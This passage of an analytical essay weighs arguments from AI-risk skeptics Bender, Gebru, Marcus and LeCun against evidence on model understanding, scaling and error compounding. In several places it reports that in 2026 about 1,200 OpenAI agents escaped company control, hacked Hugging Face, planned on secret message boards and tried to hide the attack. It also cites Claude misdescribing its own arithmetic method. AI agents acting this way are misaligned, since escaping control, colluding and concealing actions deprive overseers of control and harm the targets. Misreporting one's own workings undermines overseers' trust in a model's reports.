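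The first sentence of the Future of Life Institute's letter stated that "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, and a footnote cited 12 works in support, starting with "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". "Stochastic Parrots" had denied that language models understand language at all, so it could hardly have shown what follows when such models compete with human intelligence. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Reuters that citing someone only meant claiming that they endorsed that one sentence. That defence doesn't help, because the sentence didn't fit the paper's view of language models.

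Bender objected within a day or so of the letter's release. She wrote that the risks "have never been about 'too powerful A.I.'" and listed concentrated power, oppression, and damage to the information ecosystem and to nature (Kahn, 2023, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*). On 31 March all four authors replied through the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru had founded after leaving Google. They welcomed some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for machine-made text and images, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these (DAIR, 2023). They wanted regulators to make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products produce, and they wanted the people most affected, such as gig workers, artists and migrants, to have a say.

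The "Stochastic Parrots" authors unfairly accused the letter of addressing none of the ongoing harms. The spread of synthetic media was second on their own list of those harms, and the letter's signatories had asked whether machines should be allowed to flood information channels with propaganda. The signatories had also called for liability for harm caused by AI. The two documents' recommendations for governments overlap a good deal more than their tone suggests.

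### Two arguments in the reply

In its reply, DAIR argues that the "powerful digital minds" are imaginary. It calls the risks hypothetical and the apocalypse "fantasized", and complains about language that inflates what automated systems can do. It also argues that talk of such minds draws attention away from present harms and shifts the blame from companies to their products.

The second argument takes up most of the reply and supports nearly everything the authors ask for. If they became convinced that human-level systems were two years away, they would still want disclosure, accountable companies and a say for workers, and they would probably worry even more about concentrated power. Their proposals therefore don't depend on doubts about whether such systems are feasible.

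The claim that the minds in question are imaginary does support the authors' dismissal of existential risk. Attention to one danger distracts from another only if the first deserves less attention than it gets. The reply makes that part of its case with words like "imaginary" and "fantasized", and the authors give very little argument for them. They refer back to the 2021 paper, which explains why people see a mind behind fluent text. That is a good reason to distrust one's impressions of a chatbot, but it is little evidence of what the next systems will be able to do. The reply as a whole therefore relies more on the distraction argument, but its dismissal of extinction relies more on the claim about imaginary minds, which has less support.

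### Testing the parrot claim

Bender and Koller made part of their claim easy to test by naming a task they said a language model couldn't do. They asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals" and got seven, six, ten and five, and a line of dialogue with no number in it. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any system trained only to predict text.

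This soon proved wrong. GPT-3 was a pure language model in that sense, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reported that it got every two-digit addition right after seeing some worked examples in the prompt. It also got about 80% of three-digit additions right, and fewer than 1% of those appeared in its training text, so memorisation can't explain the result. Bender and Koller had also argued that an octopus without meaning would have to memorise infinitely many replies, since people constantly think of new things to say. But later models routinely answer new questions without having memorised the answers.

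Performance can't refute the claim about meaning itself. Bender and Koller discuss the possibility that a program trained only on separate collections of French and English text could learn to translate as well as one trained on matched sentences. This would seem to contradict them, but they write that one could then conclude that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. One could say the same about arithmetic, programming or any other task. Because the claim is compatible with every possible success, nobody can use it to predict that a machine will fail at something dangerous.

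The argument is also narrower than its popular version. Bender and Koller exempt systems that learn from more than bare text, such as photographs, conversations labelled by whether they succeeded, and programs that come with tests of the correct output. Modern developers use all of these, and the rewards they give in post-training come close to supplying what bare text lacks. So the octopus argument, on its own terms, doesn't show that a model of 2026 lacks meaning.

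### What experiments find inside the models

Bender and colleagues wrote that a language model's text is not grounded in "any model of the world". This claim is about more than the definition of meaning, and researchers can investigate it by examining the network.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on records of the board game Othello. The records listed only the names of squares in the order of play, without the board or the rules. The researchers then trained a second network, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. The probe got about 2% of squares wrong, compared with about 26% for an untrained model. To test whether the model used this information, they changed its activity so that it encoded a different board. Its next moves then fitted the altered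 board, even when no legal game could produce that board.

The Othello model had worked out the layout of the board from a list of names of squares, although the layout wasn't in the list. But Othello is a small, closed system, and a board position isn't a communicative intent, so Bender and Koller could accept the result and keep their definition of meaning.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. They asked it to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered Austin. Inside the network they found a pattern of activity that corresponded to Texas, a word that wasn't in the sentence. When they replaced that pattern with the one for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. The model had gone from city to state to capital,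 which is hard to describe as stitching together sequences it had seen before.

The same study also gives Bender some support. When the model added 36 and 59, it estimated the rough size of the sum along one path and worked out the last digit along another. When the researchers asked how it had done this, it described carrying the one, as schoolchildren learn to do. This sounded like a report of its own workings, but it described a method the model hadn't used. The researchers also say that their method gives a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they try, so the model may be using cruder methods on many of the others.

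Together, these results are strong evidence against "haphazardly stitching" as a description of how models work. They don't show that a model means what it writes, is conscious, or can be held responsible for a falsehood. The 2021 authors cared most about responsibility.

AI can be dangerous even while those questions remain unanswered. In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction, a columnist replied in TechCentral.ie's *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems* that a language model cannot decide to wipe out humanity, because it "lacks a mind" and has no mental model of the world. People often attribute this inference to the parrots paper, but its authors never quite made it. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* described the best available counterexample to the inference. During a test run that summer,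 some 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped the company's control and hacked Hugging Face, an AI company where Margaret Mitchell was chief ethics scientist in 2023. They used secret message boards they had built to plan the attack and attempts to cover it up.

The columnist called the breach extremely bad but attributed it to simulated thought and poor security, and The Nation agreed that the agents showed no superhuman intelligence. Both descriptions may be accurate, but somebody still has to stop an attack by agents that only simulate planning. The incident therefore refutes the columnist's reasoning, but it doesn't establish Coxon's conclusion, because one hacked company is a very long way from extinction.

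### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

The distraction argument rests on a claim about people's attention. Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of that claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how serious they would be.

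In the first experiment, the extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. Ratings for immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points, though they should have dropped if attention were a fixed quantity.

In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference just missed the usual threshold for significance after a correction for the number of comparisons. The drop did not reappear in the third and largest experiment, which involved 4,800 Americans. People in that experiment also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

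These survey experiments are decent evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make ordinary readers stop caring about bias or misinformation. They are weaker evidence about Bender and Gebru's complaint, which concerns journalists, lawmakers and funders. A survey participant can rate two dangers as serious without choosing between them, but newspapers have limited front-page space and legislatures have limited time. The experiments also measured the effect of a single exposure, while the critics object to years of coverage. The California legislative record that Swoboda and colleagues examined is consistent with the survey results, but it covers only one state.

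Warnings of extinction may be a poor way to hold the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want more people to engage with AI policy, argue that campaigns about existential risk have not produced lasting mobilisation, and that concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, people who warn of extinction have more reason to complain about their own message than about the people who warn of present harms.

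The two kinds of harm also overlap. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist whose work the pause letter also cited, had argued that AI already in use could affect decisions about climate change and nuclear war. She told Reuters, as BusinessWorld reported, that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks". Someone who holds this view can reject the letter's talk of digital minds and still worry about catastrophe.

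### Bender and Gebru since 2025

Bender set out her position in a book, *The AI Con* (2025), written with Alex Hanna, a sociologist and DAIR's director of research. They treat "AI" as a marketing term for many unrelated kinds of automation. They group the "doomers" who fear superintelligence with the "boosters" who promise it, because both tell the public that the technology is immensely powerful and on its way. So they regard warnings from inside the industry as more advertising.

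Others took up that argument in the alarm after Coxon's resignation. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), wrote that insiders who predict extinction are really saying that their work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. That suspicion is reasonable when a company is raising money, but it fits Coxon badly, since he resigned from one AI company and accused both it and a former employer of gambling with people's lives. And a motive to exaggerate a danger isn't evidence about how large the danger is, just as an oil company's motive to play down climate change isn't evidence about how sensitive the climate is to carbon dioxide.

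An essay in Prospect that autumn quoted Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". According to the essay, journalists believed whatever industry insiders told them and put critics in a "sceptics box". Bender wanted many kinds of expertise to counter the power that technology companies were amassing. This criticism of the coverage is fair, and it would be just as fair if the insiders turned out to be right.

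Gebru, who won a Right Livelihood Award in 2026, told CNN that treating AI mainly as a national security issue doesn't help society. According to Fakti.bg's summary of the interview, *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, she thinks hypothetical scenarios about autonomous machines draw attention away from discrimination, opaque decisions and corporate power. Her argument about power has changed little since 2023.

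A Spanish-language article in MDZ, *Por qué el discurso apocalíptico de la IA es una cortina de humo*, reports Gebru's view that OpenAI uses advances in mathematics to impress ordinary people and to spread a false story about a superintelligence that does not yet exist. OpenAI may well publicise its theorems to attract investors, but that does not make the proofs any less valid. Hardly anyone who fears superintelligence believes that it already exists. Coxon warned about what the companies are racing to build, and to dismiss that warning, Gebru would need to show that they are unlikely to succeed soon.

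## Gary Marcus, who doubts language models and wants them regulated

Gary Marcus has argued for years that the companies racing to build superintelligence are unlikely to succeed soon with their present methods. He is a cognitive scientist, a professor emeritus at New York University and a founder of a machine-learning company that Uber bought in 2016. He still considers language models dangerous, partly because he thinks they work badly. He signed the pause letter and asked the US Senate for safety reviews of AI products.

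### The technical case

Marcus's objection is older than large language models. He explained it to Hoffmann, in *‘Not on the Best Path’*, with an experiment from 1998. He trained small neural networks to copy a number, f(x) = x, using only even numbers written in binary. The networks could copy some even numbers that were not in the training data, but they systematically failed on odd ones. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the training data included no examples of a final 1.

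Marcus concluded that neural networks are good at interpolation (filling gaps between examples) and bad at extrapolation (going beyond them). He thinks language models have the same weakness. They imitate how people use language, so they do well on problems close to their training text and break down on problems further from it. A model asked to get a man, a woman and a boat across a river may give an answer that resembles the textbook one but contains absurd steps. It may also invent facts, because it imitates how people write about facts without checking them.

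Marcus's remedy is neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic AI, the rule-based approach of the 1970s. He compares neural networks to the fast, reflexive thinking in Daniel Kahneman's psychology, and symbolic AI to the slow, deliberate thinking. He expects the combination to get the field only part of the way to AGI.

Marcus told Hoffmann that language models don't really have a representation of what a man or a boat is. That is too strong, given the experiments that found representations of the board in the Othello model and of Texas in Claude. The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that models have such representations but use them unreliably on unfamiliar problems. But reliability can improve gradually, and we can't infer from the weaker claim where the improvement will stop.

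### Hitting a wall

In March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT, Marcus published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". He was attacking the idea that more data and more chips would be enough to reach AGI. Two years earlier, OpenAI researchers had reported that a model's prediction error falls with computing power according to a power law:

> error = a × (computing power)^(−b)

If b were 0.05, for instance, every tenfold increase in computing power would cut the error by about 11%. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) reprinted his two main objections, that error in predicting words doesn't measure comprehension and that the formula describes a trend that might end, as Moore's Law arguably did for computer chips.

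Both objections are sound, though neither implies a date. Marcus also says he foresaw "diminishing returns", but a power law has diminishing returns built in. Even if the trend continues perfectly, each further 11% cut in error takes ten times as much compute as the last. To show that scaling had failed, he needed evidence that models were doing worse than the formula predicts, or that lower error had stopped bringing new skills.

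Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Yann LeCun, then at Meta, mocked the essay. By the end of 2024, others in the industry shared some of Marcus's doubts. The investor Marc Andreessen said that models were hitting a ceiling, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made the same comparison with Moore's Law. Elon Musk then announced Grok 3, which had used 15 times the computing power of Grok 2. Marcus found that it invented an earthquake in Montana and could not label the parts of a bicycle.

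He took this as proof that pure scaling had failed. Companies were already giving models extra computing time to reason, which Marcus expected to help mostly in mathematics and programming, where developers can generate huge amounts of practice material with verified answers. He expected it to help less in the open-ended real world.

### What Marcus conceded about Claude Code

In February 2025, Marcus wrote that nobody had managed "a true quantum leap forward". In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, published in April 2026, he gave that title to Claude Code, an Anthropic program in which a language model writes and runs software. A month later, in a post on X, Marcus (2026) called Claude Code "still not AGI" but the biggest advance since GPT-4.

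Marcus credited Claude Code's success to the conventional code around the model and did not concede that scaling had worked. He pointed to 53 symbolic tools and 500,000 lines of such code, including a set of if-then rules with 486 branch points, nested 12 levels deep. He called Claude Code the most neurosymbolic thing he had ever seen, and its success "complete vindication for everything I have said since 2001".

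A reader of Marcus's blog called this victory lap unearned, saying the code was only scaffolding to control an erratic model. A user of the forum Hacker News accused him of retreating from a bold claim, that language models are the wrong approach, to a modest one, that they need help from ordinary code. Another user replied by quoting a 2018 passage in which Marcus wrote that researchers needn't abandon deep learning and should treat it as one tool among many.

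The 2018 passage shows that Marcus didn't change his story, but it doesn't show that he was vindicated. Nearly all software consists of loops and if-then rules, so a prediction that AI products would need some was very likely to come true. A better test would be to run the same half a million lines of code around a weak language model and a strong one. If the weak one did nearly as well, the product's success would be due to the code.

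If Marcus is right about the credit, though, the hybrid method he had recommended for 25 years arrived while he was still predicting trouble for the industry, and it came from one of the companies he had accused of taking the wrong approach. Doubts about language models reassure people about AGI only if no better method is coming soon, and by his account a company is already selling one.

### Mediocre AI

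In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, published the day the pause letter became public in March 2023, Marcus explained why he had started to worry. He still thought that language models had little to do with AGI, but he feared what he called mediocre AI, meaning unreliable AI that huge numbers of people use and connect to other software. He argued that the amount of damage depends less on intelligence than on power, "which often caches out as access", and that one idiot with the nuclear codes could, in principle, destroy the world.

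Access was growing fast. One start-up had just raised $350 million to let language models operate practically any software. Marcus also cited a Europol report on how criminals could use the models for fraud, propaganda and terrorism. He thought such terrorism could lead to a nuclear war or a deliberate pandemic, but refused to say how likely that was. He said a figure of 1% that he had posted online was only a thought experiment, "but it’s not 0%".

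His technical doubts support this warning. At a conference in December 2025, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*, he said that nobody can really align language models. They hallucinate even when developers tell them not to, and they might also fail to follow an instruction not to harm people. A safety rule learned from examples may fail on a case unlike them, just as the networks of 1998 failed on odd numbers.

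An unreliable language model makes a poor weapon when every step has to work. But a swindler who sends a million messages needs only a few to succeed, and propaganda doesn't have to be accurate, so Marcus's low opinion of the models is no reason to worry less about these uses.

### The pause letter and the Senate

In *A temporary pause on training extra*, Marcus announced that he had signed the letter because he supported its spirit, which was to proceed with caution until people understood the risks better. A few days later, in *I am not afraid of robots*, he admitted that he disliked its hype about imminent AGI and had never expected a moratorium, but had signed to help build a coalition. He would have preferred to let research continue and temporarily ban wide deployment until governments could require phased testing, as they do for medicines. He was also angry with Timnit Gebru's institute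 for attacking the letter, since presumably neither side wanted a GPT-5.

Marcus's worry had risen from 6 to 9 on a scale of one to ten within a year. He attributed this more to people's behaviour than to advances in technology. Microsoft, for example, had kept its Bing chatbot running after an alarming conversation with a journalist. If corporate recklessness raised his worry, slower AI progress would not be enough to lower it.

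In May 2023 he declined to sign a one-sentence statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Some of the signatories were building AI systems themselves, and in CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023) he asked why they were working on this at all. He told Jammot (2023), in *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*, that he wasn't very concerned about extinction "at least for now, because the scenarios are not that concrete".

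The same month, Marcus testified to a Senate subcommittee alongside Altman and Christina Montgomery of IBM. Senator John Kennedy told the witnesses to assume that some part of the AI community might kill everyone, and asked for specific rules. In Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Marcus asked for a safety review before any product reaches about a hundred million people, modelled on how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines. He also wanted a nimble agency with the power to recall products, and money for research on making AI trustworthy. AutoGPT, an early program that gave a language model access to the internet and to source code, frightened him, and he wanted outside experts to check such products for security problems first.

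Altman also wanted an agency, but one that would license systems above a certain level of capability. He told another senator that licensing wasn't meant for what models could do at the time. Marcus had a lower opinion of the technology than Altman did, but in this exchange he was asking for earlier regulation. His review would have applied at once, because it depended on the number of users.

Marcus has continued to call for regulation. In 2024, according to GeekWire, he again proposed that risky new kinds of AI go through an approval process like the FDA's. In May 2026, he co-wrote a commentary in Fortune complaining that the United States had 1,200 AI bills and no good test for any of them.

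### The charge of false comfort

In December 2024, the technology journalist Casey Newton accused AI skeptics of offering false comfort. In Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, he described a camp that thinks AI "is fake and sucks", and argued that its members were so focused on what models couldn't do that they overlooked growing dangers. He granted that Marcus didn't quite belong to this camp, but thought Marcus's arguments lent it academic credentials.

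In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus replied that a stupid AI can be dangerous too, and that skeptics like him document risks and criticise people such as LeCun who play them down. He wrote that he would bet a lot of money on diminishing returns, but not the entire species. He argued that even a 5% chance that he was wrong was reason enough to start preparing immediately, since a global treaty might take a decade.

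Newton has a point that other people can use Marcus's doubts to dismiss AI risk. The TechCentral.ie columnist who dismissed Coxon because language models lack a mind made roughly the inference Newton feared. Marcus himself doesn't make it. If he became convinced that AGI was a year away, he would want the same regulation, only faster, so he doesn't base his policy on his doubts about feasibility.

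### How his predictions turned out

The reception of GPT-5 is probably Marcus's clearest success. He had argued for years that a much larger model would not be the leap people expected. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Altman admitted that the company had "totally screwed up" the launch. Lichtenberg (2025), in *‘It’s almost tragic’*, described the backlash as validating Marcus. Marcus called the model underwhelming but not terrible.

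A model can fall short of expectations and get a muted reception even while progress continues. GPT-5 scored about twice as high as GPT-4 on the AGI test built by Hendrycks and colleagues. Marcus's 2022 claim of a "wall" looks even weaker, because GPT-4 itself came out a year after his essay. He was right about the narrower claim that size and data alone would not be enough, as the industry's turn to other methods shows.

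His examples of things models couldn't do have become outdated. Newton reported that GPT-4 solved the prompts Marcus had used to show earlier models failing, and he quoted Scott Alexander, who had described this as a recurring cycle in 2022. Marcus answered that developers train models on the exact examples he publishes, and that the models still fail on slight variations. That may explain some cases. But Marcus's 2024 list of weaknesses that nobody had robustly solved included mathematical reasoning, and OpenAI's models have since proved new theorems, which can't have been in their training data.

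Marcus's predictions about money have been his least accurate. Platformer quotes him as saying that the field could come to a fairly swift end and, a year later, that generative AI "will soon flame out". ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users by then. In February 2025 he expected a major correction, "possibly soon". Technology shares fell that August, but in September 2026 he complained that investors were still putting in billions.

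Marcus's predictions about harms have had mixed results. In 2023, in Briefly's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*, he predicted that whoever was better at spreading disinformation would win elections. Newton cited an overview of the 2024 elections that called AI's effect on them "the apocalypse that wasn't". Marcus was more accurate in May 2023, when he told CTech that programs like AutoGPT were a security disaster waiting to happen. Three years later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, though Marcus had mainly worried about bots writing insecure code.

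Some of his forecasts are still unresolved. In April 2026, Futurism reported his argument that AI wasn't coming for anyone's job soon. In a June 2022 Fortune article, he and the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa offered Musk a $500,000 bet on the future of AI. The offer was a good sign of his confidence, but it doesn't count as a correct forecast.

### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a British engineer, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI and a shorter time at Anthropic. He accused both companies of rushing to build self-improving superintelligence. He wrote that the people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by the end of the decade, and said that senior staff sounded calmer in the press than in private.

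TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* reported that two of his former colleagues backed him publicly. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Anthropic replied that its models had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry.

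These statements are good evidence of what people inside the companies believe. Hubinger's 10% is a personal judgement that nobody can check against past cases. In Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, Josh Marshall compared such figures to a late-night dormitory bull session.

Marcus's first response to Coxon was fairly friendly. In a passage that Marshall quoted, Marcus disagreed about timing but called Coxon's account of the thinking inside the two companies disconcerting and plausible. Marshall took this to mean that the extinction warning was "not implausible", which is a stronger claim than Marcus made.

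### Timing, motive and the difficulty of killing everyone

Coxon then told the television journalist Anderson Cooper that the human species might not be here in five years. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, replied that neither Cooper nor anyone else needed to worry about that scenario. He defended Coxon against personal attacks and agreed with him that the companies were hubristic. He then gave several reasons why he thought Coxon was wrong.

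Marcus accepts that machines will presumably become superintelligent one day, but he doesn't expect it soon. This argument depends on his doubts about language models more than his others do, and it works well against anyone who predicts that humanity will be dead by 2030. But Coxon reported a belief that AI *could* kill everyone by then, and someone who puts the chance at 10% also expects to survive. Hubinger's decade runs until 2036. Marcus had also told Hoffmann that the better idea the field needs might come tomorrow or might take more than a decade. Someone that uncertain can say disaster by 2030 is unlikely, but that isn't enough to justify telling people not to worry.

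He also doesn't believe that machines are trying to take over the world, "at least not at present nor anytime soon". This is hard to reconcile with his view that nobody can align language models. If developers can't make a model follow the instruction not to harm people, they can't promise that its successors won't pursue something nobody wanted. Marcus could answer that such erratic systems would never stick to a long plan, but that answer is weaker now that OpenAI's agents have planned an attack together and tried to hide it.

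Marcus's best argument would still apply if superintelligence arrived next year. He asks how machines would kill every last human being, even if they were superintelligent, wanted to take over, and could not be unplugged. He says he has never seen the people he calls "Doomers" address this with any sophistication, and that they know nothing about how war works.

The usual reply to Marcus's argument is that a beginner can expect to lose to a chess champion without knowing which moves will beat them. This analogy is a good reason to expect defeat, but killing eight billion people scattered across a planet is much harder than defeating them. So Marcus's argument should lower anyone's estimate of the risk of literal extinction. It should have much less effect on estimates of the risk of a permanent loss of control, which people could survive. Marcus wrote in 2023 that AI might lead to a great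 many deaths and utterly disrupt civilization without causing human extinction.

### The review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Marcus had made the same objection a year earlier, when he reviewed a bestseller by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares for the *Times Literary Supplement*. He thought the book worked as science fiction and as a call to take AI risk seriously, but found its account of how AI would exterminate people unconvincing. A review in Lawfare likewise said the book leaves questions open, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

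His advice in 2025 was gentler, however. He summed it up in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?* as "Don't panic. Don't dismiss." By September 2026 he was writing about "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies". The difference is partly due to the claims he was answering. Coxon gave a date, while Yudkowsky and Soares argue that everyone will die *if* anyone builds superintelligence, whenever that happens, so doubts about timing don't count against their claim.

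Marcus's doubts about current methods might be a reason to dismiss the warning in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book limits its claim to superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques", aPassage quoted by *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider*. If superintelligence requires a very different paradigm, the book's prediction may never apply. But Marcus prefers a hybrid of neural networks and symbolic code, and he regards Claude Code as one, so by his own description the way forward looks a good deal like current techniques.

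### Who gains from talk of doom

Marcus also complains that a decade of warnings has made the AI companies richer and more powerful. He wrote that investors add billions every time somebody screams that AI will kill everyone. The safety research that the Doomers paid for has not solved the core problem. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball calls extinction a story that the industry itself imposed. Marcus, by contrast, believes that many insiders are sincere, but he objects to the effects of their warnings.

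He may be right about the effect, but investors also had ordinary reasons to invest in products with hundreds of millions of users, and he doesn't try to separate the two causes. If he is right, people who fear extinction should think hard about how they express that fear, though that has no bearing on how likely extinction is.

In 2023 Marcus thought that criticising people for worrying about the wrong risks helped nobody, because there was "enough risk to go around". Since then, his opinion of language models has changed far less than his opinion of the people who warn about extinction. His 2026 list of their publicity successes included the pause letter, which he had signed.

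## Yann LeCun, who calls language models a dead end and extinction fears unfounded

Yann LeCun agrees with Marcus that language models won't lead to human-level intelligence, though Marcus has criticised him for playing down the dangers of AI. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning. Unlike LeCun, both now warn that AI could be catastrophic. After working as chief AI scientist at Meta, LeCun founded AMI Labs to build an alternative to language models. In January 2026 he warned in the *New York Times* that the industry was heading for a "dead end", according to a summary by NYU Courant (2026), the institute where he teaches.

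LeCun sometimes says that language models are too limited to threaten humanity, and at other times that people will keep control of their machines however intelligent the machines become. Only the first claim depends on doubts about what language models can do.

### Errors that add up

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Engineers call such models autoregressive. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* describes slides in which LeCun called these models doomed and "not controllable", and gave a mathematical reason.

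Let e be the chance that a token takes the answer away from every correct path for good. If that chance is the same at every step and doesn't depend on earlier steps, then:

> chance that all n steps are correct = (1 − e)^n

With an error rate of 1%, this gives about 37% for 100 steps and 0.004% for 1,000. Better training can make e smaller but not zero. Cutting it to 0.1% raises the figure for 1,000 steps to 37%, but at 10,000 steps the figure is about as low as before.

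A model may not recover from a mistake, because it learns mostly from text that people wrote and its own errors are often ones that people wouldn't make. *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, a critical essay that first presents his case fairly, gives the example of a chatbot that is writing about a chess game. The chatbot states that someone has captured the queen when nobody has, then continues as if that were true. Each new sentence takes it further from anything in its training data.

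Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the argument's algebra but questions its three assumptions, that errors are equally likely everywhere, independent of each other and impossible to repair. LeCun acknowledged in a 2024 interview that independence is a strong assumption (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025, *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*).

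The assumption that errors can't be repaired matters most. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, and a 20% chance at each step after that of getting back on track. The chance that it is on track then levels off at about 95%, however long the answer gets. Models that write out their reasoning do sometimes correct their own wrong answers. This doesn't help with a mistake that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of a file, but it makes a big difference to a proof or a program.

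*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested these assumptions with a deliberately simple task. The researchers gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number, then named words one at a time and asked for the running total. Even the best of the models that had to answer immediately fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes later, and larger models had the same problem. So errors are not independent, and these models' accuracy falls faster than LeCun's formula predicts. But planted errors did not have this effect on models that reason before they answer. GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

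Another team got past a million. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. They asked for each move separately, and kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of any other. If each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes agree with each other (the worst case), then:

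> chance that the correct move wins = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

At p = 99% and k = 4, the vote picks a wrong move about once in 100 million moves, so the chance of finishing the whole puzzle without a mistake is roughly 99%. Small, cheap models were good enough. The method requires someone to divide the job into steps beforehand, and few real projects can be divided into a million identical steps. Still, it shows that a very reliable system can include an unreliable model, just as reliable computer systems have included unreliable components for decades.

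Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) offer a weaker reply to LeCun in *Beyond Exponential Decay*. They argue that only 5% to 10% of tokens are hard decisions that determine the answer, and that the rest are easy to get right. But concentrating the errors doesn't help by itself. If an average error rate of 1% comes entirely from 90 hard tokens in every 1,000, each hard token has an 11% chance of being wrong, and the chance of getting all 90 right is still below 0.004%. Their argument works only if the number of hard decisions grows more slowly than the text does. They say so, but they offer this slower growth as a hypothesis and have not measured it directly.

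Researchers still worry about early errors. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) describes an early error that the model can't take back as the main structural weakness of autoregressive generation. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) derives limits on long outputs, but it assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error, which is the point in dispute. LeCun identified a real engineering problem, but he was wrong to treat it as a mathematical proof that such models are doomed. The length of the tasks AI agents can complete has since grown quickly.

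### What a child sees by the age of four

LeCun's other technical argument is that text alone carries too little information to produce human-level intelligence. A large language model might train on 20 trillion tokens, or about 60 terabytes at roughly 3 bytes each. A person reading eight hours a day would need more than 300,000 years to read that much. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain 2 megabytes a second, the child has already taken in about 115 terabytes, more than the model received, and nearly all of it is about the physical world.

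The comparison relies on bytes, which are a poor measure of knowledge. A child who stares at a wall for an hour still receives 7 gigabytes. Most of what reaches the eye is almost identical to what reached it a moment earlier, whereas a physics textbook condenses centuries of observations into a few megabytes. Children who are blind from birth miss nearly all of the 115 terabytes and still learn how objects behave. LeCun could reply that they learn by touch, which also isn't text, but that argument would depend much less on the number of bytes.

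*Contra LeCun* speculates that language may contain the patterns of human thought as well as its products, because people use it to describe the world, themselves and language itself. A model that learned to imitate enough language might pick up those patterns. In a debate with LeCun reported by The Decoder, the Google DeepMind researcher Adam Brown compared prediction to evolution, in which a simple rule applied on a huge scale produces complicated results. His evidence was that models solve Mathematical Olympiad problems that weren't in their training data.

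LeCun has a better argument about what machines still can't do. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026) reports that at a summit in India in February 2026, he asked why systems can pass the bar exam and win Olympiads when nobody has a domestic robot, or a car that can learn to drive in 20 hours of practice like a 17-year-old. Driverless taxis operate in several cities, but they needed vastly more practice. This is good evidence that people learn some things far more efficiently than present machines, but it has little bearing on danger, because a program doesn't need to be able to do housework to break into a computer.

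LeCun once made the data argument testable. On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, he described someone pushing a table with an object on it. Anyone can tell that the object will move with the table. LeCun believed that no text in the world explained this, and said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text. By 2023, OpenAI's models were answering correctly when asked what would happen to the object.

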